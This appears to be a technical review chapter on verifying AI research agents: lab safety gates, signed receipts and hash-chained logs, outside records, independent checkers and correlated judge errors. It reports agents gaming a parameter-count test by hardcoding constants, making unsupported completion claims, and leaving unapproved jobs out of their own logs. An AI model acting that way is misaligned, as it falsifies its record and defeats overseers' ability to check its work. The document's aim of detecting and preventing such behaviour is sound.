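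This works only if the controller can change the temperature enough. Once all the catalyst is in the reactor, turning off the heater may not stop the reaction. *Safe-SDL* therefore also requires a simulation before the first physical step. In its example, an agent plans to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the plan, and the agent revises it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. Checking only the pump command could have missed the danger, because the pump could deliver the catalyst all at once.

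To make such a prediction, the simulator needs a value for the heat the reaction gives off, which may not be available for a new reaction. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions in such cases, which could rule out some safe experiments. It supports its design with examples from existing laboratories and with benchmarks in which language models often fail to recognise laboratory hazards. This evidence shows a need for protection but doesn't measure how many accidents the design would prevent.

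### Is the experiment sensible or hazardous?

The designs differ most in how they deal with the experiment itself.

| Design | Valid command? | Physically safe? | Sensible or hazardous experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto campaign | Yes | Partly, through approved methods and interlocks | No |
| Ion-trap filter | Yes | Yes, within the device limits | No |
| PUDA | Yes | Partly, through allowed ranges | No |
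| LabEvolver | Yes | Yes, for the robot's actions | No |
| LabGuard | Partly | Yes, where a rule exists | Partly, for known chemical hazards |
| *Safe-SDL* | Yes | Yes, if the simulation is accurate | Partly, for hazards in its limits |

"Yes" means that the design includes such a check, not that the check always works. None of the six decides whether an experiment is worth doing. *Safe-SDL* describes a case where an AI-directed synthesis made both the intended product and a by-product of the same mass. Standard mass spectrometry didn't distinguish them at first, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. This was mainly a scientific failure rather than an accident, and a gate that checked only for valid commands and safe equipment could have allowed it.

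Liu and colleagues say that their checks don't assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous. In their campaign, chemists reviewed the reactions before anyone prepared them. Liu and colleagues suggest that El Agente Seguro, an agent for chemical safety, could assess the hazards before a researcher approves the campaign limits. Assessing them at that point would be sensible, because one approval can cover many later actions.

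*ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can review a synthesis before it starts. Its 102 cases pair each of 34 published procedures with three versions of the laboratory's records. The proposed synthesis is the same in all three, but one record either supports it, leaves out a necessary fact or contradicts it. The reviewer should approve the first version, ask a person about the second and reject the third.

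One procedure calls for 120.5 mL of a reactive magnesium compound. The pump command is the same and valid whatever the bottle's concentration, but the amount of compound delivered depends on it. At 0.48 moles per litre, this volume supplies the required 0.058 moles. At 0.20 moles per litre, it supplies only 0.024 moles, so the reviewer should reject the plan. If the record doesn't give the concentration, the reviewer should ask for it.

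A single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.4% accuracy across the three kinds of case. Its requests for help were almost as frequent when the records were complete as when something was missing. In a committee of specialist models, the program that combined their opinions discarded objections without a suitable link to a record, and approved the plan if no objections remained. In one case the program therefore failed open, turning a rejection into an approval.

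ChemTriage, a system by Zhang, Hao and colleagues, links each requirement to the records that support it. A cheaper model reviews the plan first. If it finds that the records do not meet an explicit requirement, the review stops and no later stage can overrule that finding. Otherwise, a stronger model reviews the original records independently.

| Comparison | Other reviewer | ChemTriage |
|---|---|---|
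| Single model, 96 shared cases | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| Committee, 84 shared cases | 45.9% | 73.1% |

ChemTriage was better than both, but it still made many mistakes, including approving the magnesium plan when the concentration was missing. The models had more trouble judging which facts mattered to the whole procedure than doing arithmetic. When they checked single quantities on their own, they were right 93.8% to 98.4% of the time.

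Even a perfect score on this test would leave some hazards unchecked. The test checks whether a laboratory can meet the requirements of a published synthesis, and a new reaction has no published requirements to compare with the laboratory's records. A chemist still needs to review such an experiment before the agent can start it.

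## Receipts: what a record of an action can and cannot prove

On Monday the researcher wants to know which of the 24 training jobs ran, what code they used, and who approved them. The agent can only give its own account of the weekend, but the researcher can check that account against the jobs' tamper-evident receipts.

### A receipt for run 17

The receipt for this job could contain these fields:

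| Field | Entry for run 17 | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Request hash | Fingerprint of the full job request | Whether the job matches the proposal |
| Policy version | Version 3 | Which rules the gate applied |
| Approver | The researcher's account | Whether this person may approve jobs |
| Permit number | 17 | Whether anyone used the permit twice |
| Time | Approved Saturday 10:02, started 10:05, ended 19:40 | Whether approval came first |
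| Code and data versions | Hashes of the script and dataset | Whether all 24 runs used the same ones |
| Outcome | Completed, with a hash of the saved model | Whether the model on disk came from this job |
| Previous receipt | Hash of receipt 16 | Whether someone changed an earlier receipt |

The agent shouldn't write the record of its own actions. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the model's tool calls writes a receipt for each one, with hashes of the input and output, and signs it with a key that the model can't reach. The model can still generate a false claim that a job ran, but it can't produce a valid receipt for that job.

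### How an edit shows up

Suppose run 19 failed, and somebody later changes "failed" to "cancelled by user" in its receipt. The hash of receipt 19 changes, so it no longer matches the hash stored in receipt 20. That person could update the stored hash, but this changes the hash of receipt 20, which breaks the link from receipt 21, and so on to the last receipt.

Recomputing the whole chain takes a fraction of a second, so the chain alone only exposes an editor who changes a receipt without updating the hashes. A digital signature on each receipt makes forgery harder, because the editor needs the secret key to sign the new versions. If the editor has the key, the remaining protection is a copy of the latest hash held by someone else. The system could send the hash of the newest receipt to a public timestamping service every hour. If the editor rewrote the chain on Sunday, it would not contain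 the hash that the service received on Saturday night.

| Change to the record | Hash chain alone | With signatures | With a hash held outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one earlier receipt | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Rewrite the chain without the key | Not detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Rewrite the chain with the key | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable, back from the last outside copy |
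| Remove the last few receipts | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable, if the outside copy covers them |
| Never record a job | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not detectable |

The outside copy must be out of reach of whoever runs the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log in the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

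### What the standards supply

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published two standards for outside logs in June 2026. RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), describes a "transparency service". Someone signs a statement and sends it to the service, which checks the signature, applies its published rules and adds the statement to an append-only log. The service then returns a "receipt", which in this standard means proof that the log contains the statement. The record of run 17 would be the statement, and the service's reply would be the receipt.

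RFC 9942 defines the format of that proof. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that run 17's record is in the log, the service supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, at most five for a log of 24 entries. The researcher recomputes the root from the record and these hashes, then checks the service's signature on it. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, also defines a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Together, these proofs let an auditor catch a service that deletes an entry or shows different histories to different people.

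The standards leave the content of the statements to the user. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that someone can sign and register a false statement, or register only some of their statements. Entries may not appear in the log in the order people signed them. Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) write in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* that the architecture also doesn't determine whether evidence is sufficient or whether an approval still applies to the current wording of a claim. A laboratory therefore has to decide what each receipt must contain and which missing receipts to treat as a problem.

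Several individual drafts, which are not IETF standards, propose rules for applying RFC 9943 to agents. They include *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) and *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026). In June, Toraman's draft described a record of "what an autonomous agent did". By August, Toraman had changed this to what the agent "was recorded as doing". The later wording is more accurate because a signature can't establish that the record is true.

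### Permission, execution and evidence

People use "receipt" for three records that prove different things.

| Record | What it documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation receipt | What the user allowed | The agent may submit these 24 jobs before Monday |
| Execution receipt | What ran | Run 17 used this script and finished at 19:40 |
| Evidence receipt | What supports a statement | B's average comes from these result files and this scoring code |

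The record for run 17 is an execution receipt. It includes the job's approval, but it can't show that the comparison of A and B is sound.

Nelson (2026) proposes a format for the delegation receipt in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*. Before the agent starts, the user signs a list of allowed and forbidden actions, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent. The signed receipt goes into an append-only log, and the agent may not act until the log entry is confirmed. If the operator later changes the instructions, the hash no longer matches and the action fails its check. To do something outside the list, such as 12 more runs of B, the agent can ask the user to sign a "micro-receipt" for that action.

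Nelson also requires a log entry for each refusal, so the researcher would learn on Monday that the agent had asked for the extra runs. Nelson acknowledges that a hash chain can't reveal that its last entries were removed, and recommends a separately monitored transparency log.

One weakness of the draft is that it makes the agent, rather than an outside gate, responsible for checking the receipt before each action. Its rule on reuse is also unclear. The explanation prohibits only simultaneous use of a receipt, but the pseudocode appears to reject a second use in the same session, which would stop the study after one job. The document is an individual draft by the developer of a service that implements it, and is due to expire on 15 December 2026.

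### Testing an evidence receipt

*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) tests a format for evidence receipts on simulated hotel sales between AI buyers and sellers. Its verifier checks whether the saved evidence is enough to recompute a reported figure and whether the records cover every planned transaction. It then returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive".

Zhu and Chang first applied the verifier to 1,392 records from an earlier study. It recomputed every economic figure exactly. Where a language model had made the offer, the verifier started from the model's recorded output, because running the model again might produce a different offer. It also matched all five verdicts from a manual audit, including one that a comparison was invalid because its two groups had used different offer formats. Zhu and Chang had done that audit themselves, so the match shows that they automated their own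 judgement faithfully but doesn't show that the judgement was right.

Zhu and Chang also asked how many of 12 kinds of claim each type of record could settle. A generic signed receipt settled none, because it left out information such as the buyer's private valuation and the rules of the experiment. A detailed receipt for each transaction settled six, and the full set of receipts plus the experiment's plan settled all 12. They designed the format around these claims, so the perfect score is expected. The zero for generic receipts is still a useful warning, since a signed record that run 17 finished with 83% accuracy doesn't let anyone recompute the 83%.

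The more demanding test used 30 new transactions, which the system listed and signed before the first one ran. With all the records present, the verifier passed both the coverage and the accounts. When Zhu and Chang withheld the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, but the verifier compared them with the signed list and marked coverage as inconclusive. The same comparison would show that only 21 of the 24 training runs had produced results. In another test, they withheld the private evidence. Coverage still passed, but the verifier could not confirm any of the economic figures.

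This was one simulated market, and a single operator held all the keys. The list reveals only when a listed transaction is missing, so an extra, unlisted one could go unnoticed. The format may also be hard for others to apply. When Zhu and Chang gave the specification to a language model and asked it to predict the verifier's answers in 11 test cases, it got three right.

### When the receipt is valid and the record is wrong

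A valid receipt can record a bad decision, because an approval the researcher clicks without reading looks the same as a careful one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm promises that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat window logs a confirmation under a user's name, but the firm's authorisation server has issued no approval for that recipient and attachment. The email breaks the firm's policy even though the user may have meant to approve it. Even a proper approval from the server would not show what the user had understood.

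A receipt can also record a false observation. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log that a coding agent's harness keeps of each run. They made the harness omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28, because nobody had changed the false entries after the harness wrote them. The same would happen in a laboratory if a pump correctly logged 5 mL from the bottle labelled "acid" but the bottle contained something else.

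Receipts can be incomplete even if nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of its 28 runs with one model, although the logs looked complete.

Zhao proves that better cryptography can't reveal actions left out of a log. If the agent runs 12 unapproved jobs in addition to the 24 approved ones and logs only the approved jobs, its log is identical to one from a weekend when it ran only those 24. No check that reads only the log can tell the two weekends apart. Signing the log or storing its hash elsewhere doesn't help, because the signatures and hashes cover only the entries that exist.

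### Who writes the record

Someone outside the agent framework has to keep a second record. Dai and colleagues used a language model to read the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16.

To create a second record, they put one logging program between the harness and the model and another around the workspace to record each process and file change. They then compared this second record with the harness's log. Anything only in the second record was an omission from the log, and anything only in the log was an invention or a change.

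The table shows how well this worked compared with reading the harness's log alone. The readers were given a different set of records from the one used for the comparison, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Altered logs detected | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 reads the log | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro reads the log | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the log | 85% | 42% |
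| Majority of three people read the log | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the outside record | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

Dai and colleagues set the comparison's rules before collecting the records in the last row. This matters because, on an earlier set of records, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean logs until they added more exceptions to the rules. The comparison also depends on where the second record comes from. When they made the harness report to both the model and the log that a failed test had passed, the record of messages to the model contained the same false result. The record of processes revealed the failure in all 11 runs where this happened, because the test program had exited with an error.

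All of these were coding tasks of up to seven minutes. Nobody has run the same test on a job scheduler or a laboratory instrument, but the same reasoning applies. A cluster's scheduler starts the jobs, and its administrators keep the log, so an agent without administrator rights can't edit the log.

| Event | Agent's own log | Scheduler's log |
|---|---|---|
| Agent submits an unapproved job | Present only if the agent wrote it down | A job with no matching permit |
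| Run 19 fails | Possibly missing or described as "cancelled" | An exit code and a time |
| Script trains on the wrong dataset | Present only if the agent noticed | Usually invisible |
| Agent chooses to repeat a run | The agent's stated reason | A second job, with no reason |

The researcher learns most from comparing both logs with the list of permits. If that list is complete, one scheduled job without a permit disproves the claim that every job had approval. To support the claim, the researcher has to match every job in the scheduler's log to a permit.

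When an agent and a person share an account, its records may not show which of them acted. In Zhao's example, the mail system recorded four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log listed three. The fourth could have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so the auditor couldn't tell who sent it. The same would happen on a cluster where the agent works under the researcher's account, as in Pegasus AI Studio. A separate label on every job the agent submits would resolve this, if the agent can't remove the label.

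An instrument's log records a narrower range of facts. In the Toronto campaign, such a log could show which well the instrument had sampled but not which oxidant the well contained, because people had filled the wells by hand.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign the receipt, so that neither the agent nor its operator can alter it. The service then encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it to a public log. For run 17, the scheduler would sign. The record would be complete only if every scheduler, instrument and storage system supported the protocol.

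### Turning a log into something readable

An accurate record of a weekend's work can contain thousands of entries. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that turns an agent's session into a graph, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and work backwards.

The software first copies the session's messages, tool calls and results without interpreting them. A language model then groups these entries into steps, such as a command with its output, and groups the steps into phases, such as inspecting data or checking results. It also links them with labels like "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". In the 24-run study, a reviewer could click on "B is better", follow "supports" to the table of averages, and open the script and the result files it used. Seeing nine files for B and 12 for A would be a strong hint that something was wrong.

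Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions. In one, an agent analysed air-quality data. Its first script failed because a software package was missing, and the graph linked the failure to the repair, the successful rerun, and the final tables and plot. In the other, an agent added a function to a software library and reported one passing test run. The graph showed two passing runs, one covering the main behaviour and a second covering a fix for missing inputs that the agent had added later. A reviewer could see which test supported which part of the work.

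These examples show what the graph can display, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers find more errors with it or how often its links are wrong. Because a model infers the links, a "supports" label might connect a claim to a file that doesn't support it. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an aid and keep the original entries one click away. Those entries come from the coding agent's own transcript, so the graph can't show anything missing from the transcript.

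### Storage and privacy

The receipts themselves need little storage or computing time. In Zhu and Chang's test, each transaction needed 9.9 KB, including its encrypted evidence, and the extra work added 0.021% to the model's running time. At that size, receipts for 24 runs would take up about 240 KB. Dai and colleagues' outside record needed at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked. As they stored it, the record took up 2.78 times the space, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step.

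The files that receipts point to can be far larger than the receipts. A hash of a saved model is 32 bytes, while the model may be many gigabytes, and nobody can recompute the model's accuracy from the hash. If the agent deletes the logs of B's failed runs, the runs' receipts will still show that they failed, but not why.

Keeping the evidence creates a privacy problem, because an auditor may need data that the study is meant to protect. Publishing only hashes does not fully protect this data. If a field contains a patient's age, anyone can hash every number from 0 to 120 and see which one matches. Zhu and Chang prevent this by mixing a long secret random value into each hash, and they encrypt the underlying data for the auditor. Someone still has to decide who counts as an auditor and when to delete the data.

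Birkholz and colleagues warn that even a log of well-protected hashes can reveal the order in which people built and uploaded files. Steele and colleagues note that a proof can also disclose the number of entries, so in a log used only for security breaches, each new notice would reveal how many came before it. A log of failed experiments would have the same problem.

Entries in an append-only log can't be deleted, so personal data should stay out of it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* keeps sensitive evidence in separate storage and publishes only its hash. The laboratory can then delete a patient's record when it has to, but afterwards nobody can recheck a result that depended on it.

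## Independent checkers: testing a result without trusting its author

Receipts can show that all 24 training jobs ran with the approved script, but not that the script computes accuracy correctly. Someone or something other than the agent has to test the result itself.

Four questions show how independent such a test is:

- **Who wrote the check?** An agent that misunderstands how to compute accuracy will probably repeat the mistake in its own test.
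- **What information does it use?** A reviewer who reads only the agent's report can't notice runs that the report leaves out.
- **Can it block the result?** If the agent can publish despite an objection, the check is only advice.
- **Does it err on the same cases as the agent?** Two different models can make the same mistake.

The table compares four possible checks on the claim "B is more accurate than A." The last column is a judgement, not a measurement.

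| Check | Written by | Information used | Shares the agent's mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rereads its report | The agent | Its own account | Usually |
| Second model reads the report | Another developer | The agent's account | Often |
| Fresh agent writes a new scoring script | Another agent | Saved models and test data | Sometimes |
| Fixed program counts finished runs | The laboratory | Scheduler's log and approved plan | Rarely |

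Any of the four could have the power to block, but a checker needs to be accurate before it gets that power. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* describes a verifier that can reject an agent's claim to have finished a task. The verifier can read the work but not change it, so it never judges its own changes. The developers also tried a second checker, but kept it advisory because only 2 of the 518 cases it would have blocked deserved it.

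### From formal proof to a model's opinion

The August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents* ranks checks in eight tiers. A check ranks higher if passing it is better evidence that the claim is true, and if it is harder for an agent to pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | Where agents use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
| 2 | Executable test | Coding |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | Self-driving laboratories |
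| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| 5 | Learned or indirect score | Automated search loops |
| 6 | Human expert's judgement | Work shared with people |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or logs | Teams of agents |
| 8 | A model's own opinion | AI judges |

An executable test might compare an equation's predictions with data that the agent never saw. Passing is good evidence that the equation predicts well, but several equations can fit the same data, so passing doesn't show that this one is the true physical law.

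Agents can also exploit a badly written test. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system whose agents had to build the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. The score depended on the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. One agent cut the count from five to one by rewriting four parameters as constants in the code, where the test didn't count them.

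A physical measurement doesn't depend on the agent's opinion, but it covers only what the instrument records. An agent can obtain a genuine measurement of a new material and attach an invented explanation for the material's behavior. Outside measurements also rarely guide the agents in the survey. Nine systems used their results to choose the next step, but only CAMEO based that choice on an outside check. CAMEO is a materials-research system from 2020 that predates language-model agents.

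Checking that citations are accurate is a weak test of a result, because an accurate citation may not support the conclusion. Having a model grade its own work is weaker still. In tests of the chemistry agent ChemCrow, GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it did this.

The order of the middle tiers is debatable. The survey ranks learned scores above human experts, although it notes that agents can game such scores. An agent has far more chances to find weaknesses in a scoring model it trains against thousands of times than in the judgment of an expert who sees only the final result.

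The ladder applies to individual claims, not whole systems. In the 24-run study, a program can recompute each model's accuracy, which is a tier 2 check, but the claim that B is better "for models of this kind" would still rest on expert judgement. A reader who sees the first claim pass a strong test may wrongly assume the second did too.

Outsiders often can't run the stronger checks because they lack the material. Of the 24 research systems in the survey, 83% had released their code and 67% had disclosed how they selected results. Only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking that an idea was new. One person did the main classification of the systems. A second person did a limited check of ten systems and agreed with 90% of the judgements about released material but only 60% of those about novelty checks.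 The survey didn't test whether the released code runs.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program, tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The test is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than at their peak. The model found the proof on 18 October, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). OpenAI published both versions.

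Lean checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches Sogge's conjecture. The new proof covers every dimension. If the formal statement had accidentally covered only two dimensions, Lean would still have accepted a correct proof of it, but the result would not have been new, because three mathematicians had proved that case seven years earlier, in 2019.

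Definitions can cause subtler mismatches. If someone declares the numbers in a Lean statement to be natural numbers, which can't be negative, then 2 − 5 equals 0, so a theorem that uses this subtraction can be true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. A reader also has to check that nobody added an unproved assumption as an axiom. These checks take far less work than checking the whole proof, because the reader needs only the statement, its definitions and the list of axioms.

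Checking can still fall behind when a model produces many proofs at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of results on 6 October. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 problems in the release, 42% of them with a complete Lean certificate. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of some of the papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

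A Lean proof may also cover only part of what a paper claims. In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One counterexample disproves the conjecture, but the papers also claim that infinitely many exist.

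### EviBound: one gate before the run and one after

Most research claims have no formal statement to prove. A more modest check is to ask whether the files and records behind a claim exist at all. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, built a system that does this for machine-learning tasks:

1. **Contract.** AI agents list what must exist if the task succeeds: an identifier for the run, a "finished" status, certain output files and certain measurements.
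2. **Gate before execution.** The system rejects a contract with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD". Three AI agents must also approve it, each with a confidence of at least 0.7.
3. **Execution.** The code runs in a sandbox and records its results in MLflow, a program for tracking experiments.
4. **Gate after execution.** A program looks up the run in MLflow and checks that it finished and that every required file is there. If the contract sets allowed ranges for measurements, the program checks those too.
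5. **Report or retry.** A claim that passes goes into the report. Otherwise the system goes back to the stage that seems to be at fault, with at most two retries per stage.

Chen compared three setups on the same eight tasks, all with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Setup | Unsupported completion claims | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents told to check themselves | 8 of 8 (100%) | 24 min |
| Gate after execution only | 2 of 8 (25%) | 28 min |
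| Both gates | 0 of 8 (0%) | 26 min |

The 100% is partly a result of the definition. A completion claim counted as unsupported if the evidence was missing from MLflow, but the first setup didn't require agents to record anything there. An agent could have done the task properly and still counted as a failure.

The improvement from 25% to 0% is also smaller than it looks. In both failures behind the 25%, the gate after execution detected the missing evidence and blocked the claim. The first gate therefore prevented two wasted runs, but Chen's account doesn't show that it kept any false claim out of the report. The first gate also blocked a task that the second setup had completed with evidence.

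Eight tasks are too few to show that the failure rate is close to zero. If the true rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in eight is (1 − *p*)⁸. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 31%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 31%. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 tasks without a failure. Chen argues that a small sample is enough because looking up the same run always gives the same answer, but this doesn't show how often unsupported claims would pass on other tasks.

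More importantly, a file can exist and still be wrong. Suppose the agent's scoring script tests each model on the data used to train it. MLflow would contain a finished run and a file with a plausible accuracy, and both gates would let the claim through. The gates are separate from the agent and can block it, but they examine evidence produced by the agent's own code.

In one of Chen's examples of the problem, a report gives an accuracy of 94.3% when the results file shows 76.2%. The published algorithm checks whether a recorded value is within an allowed range, not whether the report repeats it correctly. It also checks each run separately, so it can't detect that planned runs are missing.

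### A checker written without seeing the original

One way to catch a faulty scoring script is to have someone else write another. Ganesan's system does this in its autonomous mode, where agents try to improve on the best known answer to an open mathematical problem. One agent chooses the problem and writes a verifier, a program that scores solutions. A fixed program that the agents can't change tests the verifier on at least four cases with known outcomes. Another agent then looks for invalid solutions that the verifier would accept.

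After the search, a fresh agent with no internet access receives the problem statement and the best solution, but not the verifier. It writes its own checker, tests it on cases it makes up, and evaluates the solution. The fixed program then compares the two values.

In the first run, the agents looked for a large set of 16-bit words that remain distinguishable after any two bits are deleted. Two words fail this test if they share a sequence of 14 bits, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. The best set had 223 words. The fresh agent compared every pair, found no common sequence longer than 13 bits, and agreed with the verifier that the set was valid. This check cost $0.19 of the run's $9.86 total.

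The two checkers agreed in all three autonomous runs, each of which tied the existing record. This is encouraging, but the solutions were valid each time, so we learn little about how many errors the fresh checker would catch. A better test would include wrong solutions.

Other parts of the system did encounter errors. In the first run, the agent that chose the problem wrongly gave the record as 215 words. The auditing agent found a public set of 223 words and rejected the task. Without this audit, the system could have rediscovered a known answer and reported it as a new record.

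In the second run, no check caught that the score was reversed. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. A solution with 186 comparisons scored a perfect 1.0, while the record scored 0.455 and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The fresh agent receives only the highest-scoring solution, so it could have correctly confirmed the 186-comparison solution while one with 179 went unreported. No agent found a solution with 179, so the mistake didn't change the outcome.

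In the 24-run study, a fresh agent could receive the saved models, the test data and a written definition of accuracy, but not the original script. If that script mistakenly measured accuracy on the training data, the fresh agent's results would probably differ from the original ones. The fresh agent should receive every saved model, because it can't detect a biased selection from only the models the first agent chose. Both agents could still misread the definition in the same way, much as a Lean proof can be correct but prove the wrong statement.

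### Fixed rules and model judges

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) separates two kinds of check. Deterministic checks apply fixed rules, such as whether an answer is empty or has the right type. A model judge handles questions of meaning that no rule can settle, such as whether the evidence supports the answer. Either can force a retry, and if the retries run out, the agent must decline to answer.

In a pilot with 47 runs, Afoud and Wu tested five setups in which a small language model had to answer questions that require several linked searches. The two setups without checks answered nothing in ten runs each. A setup with deterministic checks answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. But there were only five questions, and the second attempt at each gave the same result as the first, so this amounts to four of five questions answered correctly.

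Across the pilot, nine rejections led the agent to a different answer that the system then accepted. Deterministic checks produced eight of these corrections from 24 rejections, and model judges produced one from three, so the correction rate was one third for both. The deterministic checks needed no extra model calls.

The pilot can't show that the checks caused the improvement, because the setups with checks also had loop controls, including one that stopped the agent from repeating an identical action. The unchecked agents typically failed by repeating the same search, which that control alone might have prevented.

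The judges were also limited because they were the same model as the agent. One judge rejected all five plans it reviewed, mostly because they didn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan can do. The only useful correction came from a judge that flagged a placeholder the agent had submitted instead of an answer. Afoud and Wu could then write a rule for this in three lines of code. They suggest using judges during development, turning the errors that judges repeatedly catch into rules, and keeping judges for questions of meaning.

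Fixed rules miss errors that nobody has written a rule for. In one question, the agent identified the wrong navigator at the second step and then searched for facts about that person. Each intermediate answer had the right type and came from a retrieved text, so it passed every rule.

For the comparison of A and B, rules could check that no runs are missing, and a judge could then read the draft for claims that go beyond the results.

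### When two checkers miss the same error

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong results. How many errors get past both depends on whether they miss the same ones. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

With both rates at 10%, this becomes 1% + 9% × *r*.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss |
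|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (the same errors) | 10% |

When the correlation between two checkers' misses is 0.5, each checker also misses more than half of the errors that the other misses. If both miss exactly the same errors, the second checker catches no additional ones.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 language models judge whether claims were true, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and 0.26 between families.

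Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps only modestly. In the example, it would reduce the share of errors that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both miss rates to 5% would reduce that share to 2.0%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36. In the actual data, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

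Gorbett and colleagues also looked at the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On a fourth, made up of simple factual statements, the figure was below 3%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

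Adding more models to a vote does little to solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that *k* correlated votes are worth:

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. In the Colombian law test, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

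With three or more checkers, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found, across 67 models, that estimates based on pairwise correlations understated this rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions. On multiple-choice questions, the models almost never all failed together. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a group of checkers look safer than it would be for research, which has no list of possible answers to choose from.

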